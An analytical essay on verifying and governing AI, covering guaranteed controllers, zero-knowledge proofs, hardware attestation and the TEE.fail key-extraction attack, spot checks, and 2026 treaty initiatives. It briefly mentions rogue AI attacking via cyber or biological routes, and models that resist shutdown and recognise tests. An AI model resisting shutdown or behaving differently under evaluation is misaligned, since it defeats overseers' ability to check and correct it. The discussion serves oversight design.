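A consortium could meet every target in its founding agreement and still change very little, because a guarantee covers only those who use the guaranteed system. If the laboratory proves that its heating controller never lets the pipes freeze, the proof does not protect a town that buys a cheaper controller elsewhere. It also does not stop a company from running a dangerous model without a gatekeeper.

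### What adopters give up

The largest sacrifice is generality. Adopters also pay for measurements and audits, and they lose some performance whenever the gatekeeper blocks a safe command.

Suppose a heating company spends €10 million a year on fuel. An unverified AI controller would cut the bill by 8% and a guaranteed one by 6%, so the guarantee costs €200,000 a year. If a midwinter failure would do €20 million of damage, the guarantee is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of failure by at least one percentage point. But most of the damage would fall on the households. A company that expects to pay only €2 million of it would need a reduction of ten points, and would probably buy the unverified controller. Making the company liable for all the damage would change its decision, even if verification methods didn't improve.

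Some industries already accept such costs. Airlines can't carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft, so every manufacturer has to pay for certification. Most of the evidence comes from tests and documented procedures, but the rules for aircraft software let proofs replace some of the tests. Engineers used a proof method called B for the safety-critical software of Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which has run without drivers since 1998. Cloud companies rent parts of the same computer to customers who may be rivals or criminals. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, cites Amazon's proof that one customer can't break out of its compartment and interfere with another's.

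These guarantees cover narrow functions, such as keeping trains apart or isolating customers from one another, and buyers give up almost nothing they wanted to get them. The seller also has a lot to lose from a failure. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in November 2026 that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). That accountability explains the safety record of these fields better than the quality of their proofs does, which suggests that liability and certification would do more for adoption than a better verifier.

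Labenz told Dalrymple that he struggles to see how a lot of small proofs could together protect a whole society. In reply, Dalrymple started from the ways a rogue AI could attack. He thinks most of them are currently cyberattacks, which defenders can in principle stop completely. Biological attacks are harder to stop, but masks and buildings sealed against outside air can separate people from a pathogen. These defences work even if the AI's owner hasn't adopted a guaranteed system. A consortium that can't compel anyone to adopt its systems should therefore favour products that protect bystanders, although somebody still has to install them.

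### Matching a proof to a system

A buyer with a copy of the controller can run the proof checker, but must also confirm that the proof is about that exact controller. The certificate can include a digital fingerprint, which is a number, typically 256 bits long, that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. If the fingerprint the buyer calculates matches the one in the certificate, the proof applies to the buyer's file.

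This works for most of what a tools laboratory would produce, which is a good reason to publish small controllers in full. It doesn't work if the owner keeps the weights secret, or if the system runs on somebody else's computer. A government that wants assurance about a model in a rival's data centre faces both problems.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show an outsider that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Shafi Goldwasser, who later worked on self-proving models, introduced the idea with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in the 1980s.

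Suppose the secret is a number, *w*. The laboratory publishes it in a sealed form that nobody else can open and that the laboratory can't change later. The seals allow some arithmetic, so from sealed copies of *m* and *w* anyone can work out the seal of *m* + *cw*. The exchange then has three steps:

1. The laboratory picks a random number *m* and publishes its seal.
2. The outsider picks a random number *c*.
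3. The laboratory reveals *m* + *cw*, and the outsider checks it against the seals.

The arithmetic wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so the revealed total is equally likely to be any number and contains no information about *w*. A laboratory that didn't know *w* could pass only by guessing *c* in advance. Longer versions of this proof show how sealed numbers are related, for example that one is the product of two others. Since a neural network's calculation consists largely of additions and multiplications, a laboratory can use such proofs to show that a sealed set of weights produced a particular answer.

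Random checks keep the outsider's work small. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The outsider can check a claimed product with about 50 million, by multiplying both sides of the equation by one random column of numbers. A wrong product will almost never pass this check.

The laboratory has to do much more work. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, which could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. A 2025 system, zkGPT, needed just under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a far smaller model that takes a fraction of a second to run. If zkLLM's proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a pass through a model with a trillion weights would take about 19 hours. Better methods and more chips would shorten that, but a chatbot's users won't wait a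 minute for each reply.

The delay matters much less for a statement that the laboratory has to prove only once, such as that a checker has accepted a safety proof about its secret weights. A gatekeeper also greatly reduces the computation needed, because outsiders then need evidence only that each released command passed the check. The gatekeeper for a water tank does a few additions and comparisons, so the cryptography takes little computation however large the model behind it is. But this evidence covers only the calculation, so it can't show that the pump received the command that passed.

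### Confidential computing and attestation

Hardware can fill part of that gap. In confidential computing, a chip encrypts the memory a program uses, so that even the computer's owner can't read the program's data. In hardware attestation, the chip reports which program it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip, and the chip calculates a program's fingerprint when the program starts. An outsider then sends a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and the fingerprint together. The outsider checks the signature with a public key from the manufacturer. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report.

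Unlike zero-knowledge proofs, this works at close to full speed. In 2024 tests of Nvidia's H100 chips, the protection slowed typical requests to a language model by less than 7%. But the outsider has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, and anyone with such a key can forge a report.

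The attack requires physical access, so attestation is a reasonable protection for a hospital worried about curious staff at a cloud company. It is much weaker between rival states. A government that owns the data centre has full physical access and can easily spend $1,000 on an attack, and China has little reason to trust keys that an American company put into a chip.

Spot checks depend less on the chip. The owner could publish the fingerprint of every answer as the system produces it. Inspectors could later pick 300 answers at random and repeat the calculations on a computer that both sides trust. If 1% of the answers had come from a different model, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one answer in a million had, they would almost certainly miss it. Spot checks can therefore reveal that an owner has replaced the approved model, but not that the owner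 made one forbidden request. The owner's computer and the trusted one would also have to round numbers in the same way, or answers from the approved model would fail to match.

All these methods apply only to machines that the outsider knows about. A state could run the verified model in a building that inspectors visit and an unrestricted one in a secret building. Only people who track chips and electricity use could discover the second building.

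### Do the main players want an agreement?

Dalrymple no longer expects an agreement to use only verified AI. To explain why, he cites a Reuters report from late 2025 about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. He thinks the project ruins the case for a joint slowdown even if it fails, because China's leaders have reason to believe it will succeed. Their belief probably matters in part because cutting off the supply of chips is the obvious way to punish a state that breaks an agreement, and that threat is weak against a state that expects to make its own.

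He goes further and says that some players would now rather race than have everyone slow down. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two powers each gain 100 from unrestricted AI unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability *p* and in which each loses 900. If both use only verified AI, each gains 10 and there is no catastrophe. Racing is worth 100 − 1,000*p* to each power on average, which is more than 10 whenever *p* is below 9%.

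Suppose a power that secretly races while the other keeps its word gains 150 if nothing goes wrong. Cheating is then worth 150 − 1,050*p*, which is more than 10 whenever *p* is below about 13%. Neither side wants an agreement if the risk is 5%, and neither would gain by breaking one if it is 50%. The risk has to be between 9% and 13% for both sides to want an agreement that each is also tempted to break. In that range, an agreement depends on each side being able to check the other's systems.

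Dalrymple's view fits this pattern. He says coordination would be easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was at least 50%, but his estimate has fallen from over 70% in 2022 to below 5%. More useful verified systems could make an agreement more attractive, though proofs can't create one that neither side wants. If research raised the value of verified AI from 10 to 40 in the example, both powers would prefer an agreement at any risk above 6%. This is a stronger argument for a consortium than the hope that proofs will make rivals trust each other, but such an increase would require guarantees for many tasks that nobody can yet specify.

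Dalrymple also concedes that a serious accident could change the players' minds, and he still considers a narrower agreement between the United States and China feasible. Both would keep their most capable models from the public and let only vetted organisations use them. Both could keep racing, so neither would give up much. A consortium could contribute to this agreement more easily than to a ban on unverified AI, because engineers know how to specify a requirement like "only these accounts may use the model" and prove that a system meets it. But access rules don't help once somebody publishes a model's weights.

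### A laboratory or an inspectorate

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, thinks that a CERN for AI distracts from more urgent work, because AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. Segerie expects that governments would fund only a new developer two or three generations behind the leading companies, which would do little for safety. Merging those companies would help, but their leaders are unlikely to agree to it. Segerie instead wants states to agree on binding red lines now, then create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to check that states keep their commitments.

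This is a good objection to a laboratory that trains frontier models, particularly one that governments justify by competitiveness. It is much weaker against a laboratory that builds verification tools, because inspectors need such tools. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but an inspector judging whether a model would resist being shut down has to rely mainly on tests, which the model may recognise. The same difficulty affects a proposal from CeSIA and two other organisations, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), that governments limit recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). To enforce a limit, someone has to decide how much of a new model's code an AI may write.

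Segerie replies that politics comes first and the technical details follow. The EU, for example, passed its AI Act before anyone had defined every threshold, and experts are still working them out. The argument for that order is persuasive. States could start with limits that need no new science, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, and should not delay them until a heating controller has run for a year. But filling in the details requires experts, who have to be found or trained, and measuring equipment, which takes years to develop, so that work should not wait for a treaty.

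The two institutions compete for diplomats' time and political credit more than for money. A government that has just opened a laboratory may feel that it has dealt with AI safety. This is the part of Segerie's objection that better engineering can't answer. But the institutions complement each other, because a certificate can show that a known system stays within its limits, while an inspectorate can look for unknown systems.

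### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

Four national or international initiatives from autumn 2026 give some evidence about these positions. None requires a quantitative guarantee, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of a given harm, and none funds joint research on guarantees.

| Initiative | Who backed it | Closest thing to a technical standard | Closest thing to joint research |
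|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory tests before release, common standards | Access to scientific capacity for every region |
| White House accord, September | President Trump and six American companies | Internal controls that outside auditors assess | Regular meetings on best practice |
| Paris Call, November | Nine states and nine companies | A common framework for evaluating models | A public collection of test methods and results |
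| UN appeal, November | Secretary-General Guterres | Common methods to evaluate and verify risks | A proposal for shared regional pools of chips |

The September call goes furthest towards an inspectorate. Its signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when AI reaches certain capabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Verification here means checking that others comply, not proving theorems. The signatories don't say which capabilities would trigger a meeting. Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

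The White House accord covers six of the most important American companies but creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for standards on internal controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

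The Paris Call commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down their own models, and signatories to common technical standards and alerts about serious incidents. The first reports listed six countries, but the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, now including Japan and the United Kingdom. The US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions but didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that it is too weak to be effective (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

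Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and back it with independent oversight. Participants also proposed pools of graphics processors for countries that lack them (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries would share chips much as they share accelerators at CERN, but to gain computing power rather than to do safety research. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

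Dalrymple's pessimism looks justified so far. The United States and China stayed out of both multilateral declarations, which ask for far less than the exclusive use of verified AI. The American companies accepted auditors, but an audit doesn't require them to give up any capability that customers pay for. Segerie was right that political will is scarce, for red lines as much as for laboratories. Governments discussed tests, audits and a possible inspectorate in the autumn, but no state accepted a binding limit.

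The signatories of all these documents rely on standards that don't yet exist, which also gives some support to the argument that rules need technical standards. One commitment in the accord, that companies should ensure their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, comes close to something engineers can prove. "Unintended" is too vague for a verifier to check, but a requirement that data leave a test environment only through one listed channel would be precise enough. Auditors could ask for a machine-checked proof of that and an inspection of the company's hardware setup, without needing to understand the model.

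Europe has an even more direct opportunity. Finland, France and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call and, about three weeks later, helped launch the European Future AI Initiative. They have promised common tools for evaluating frontier models and are founding a laboratory that could build some of those tools, but so far neither commitment mentions the other.
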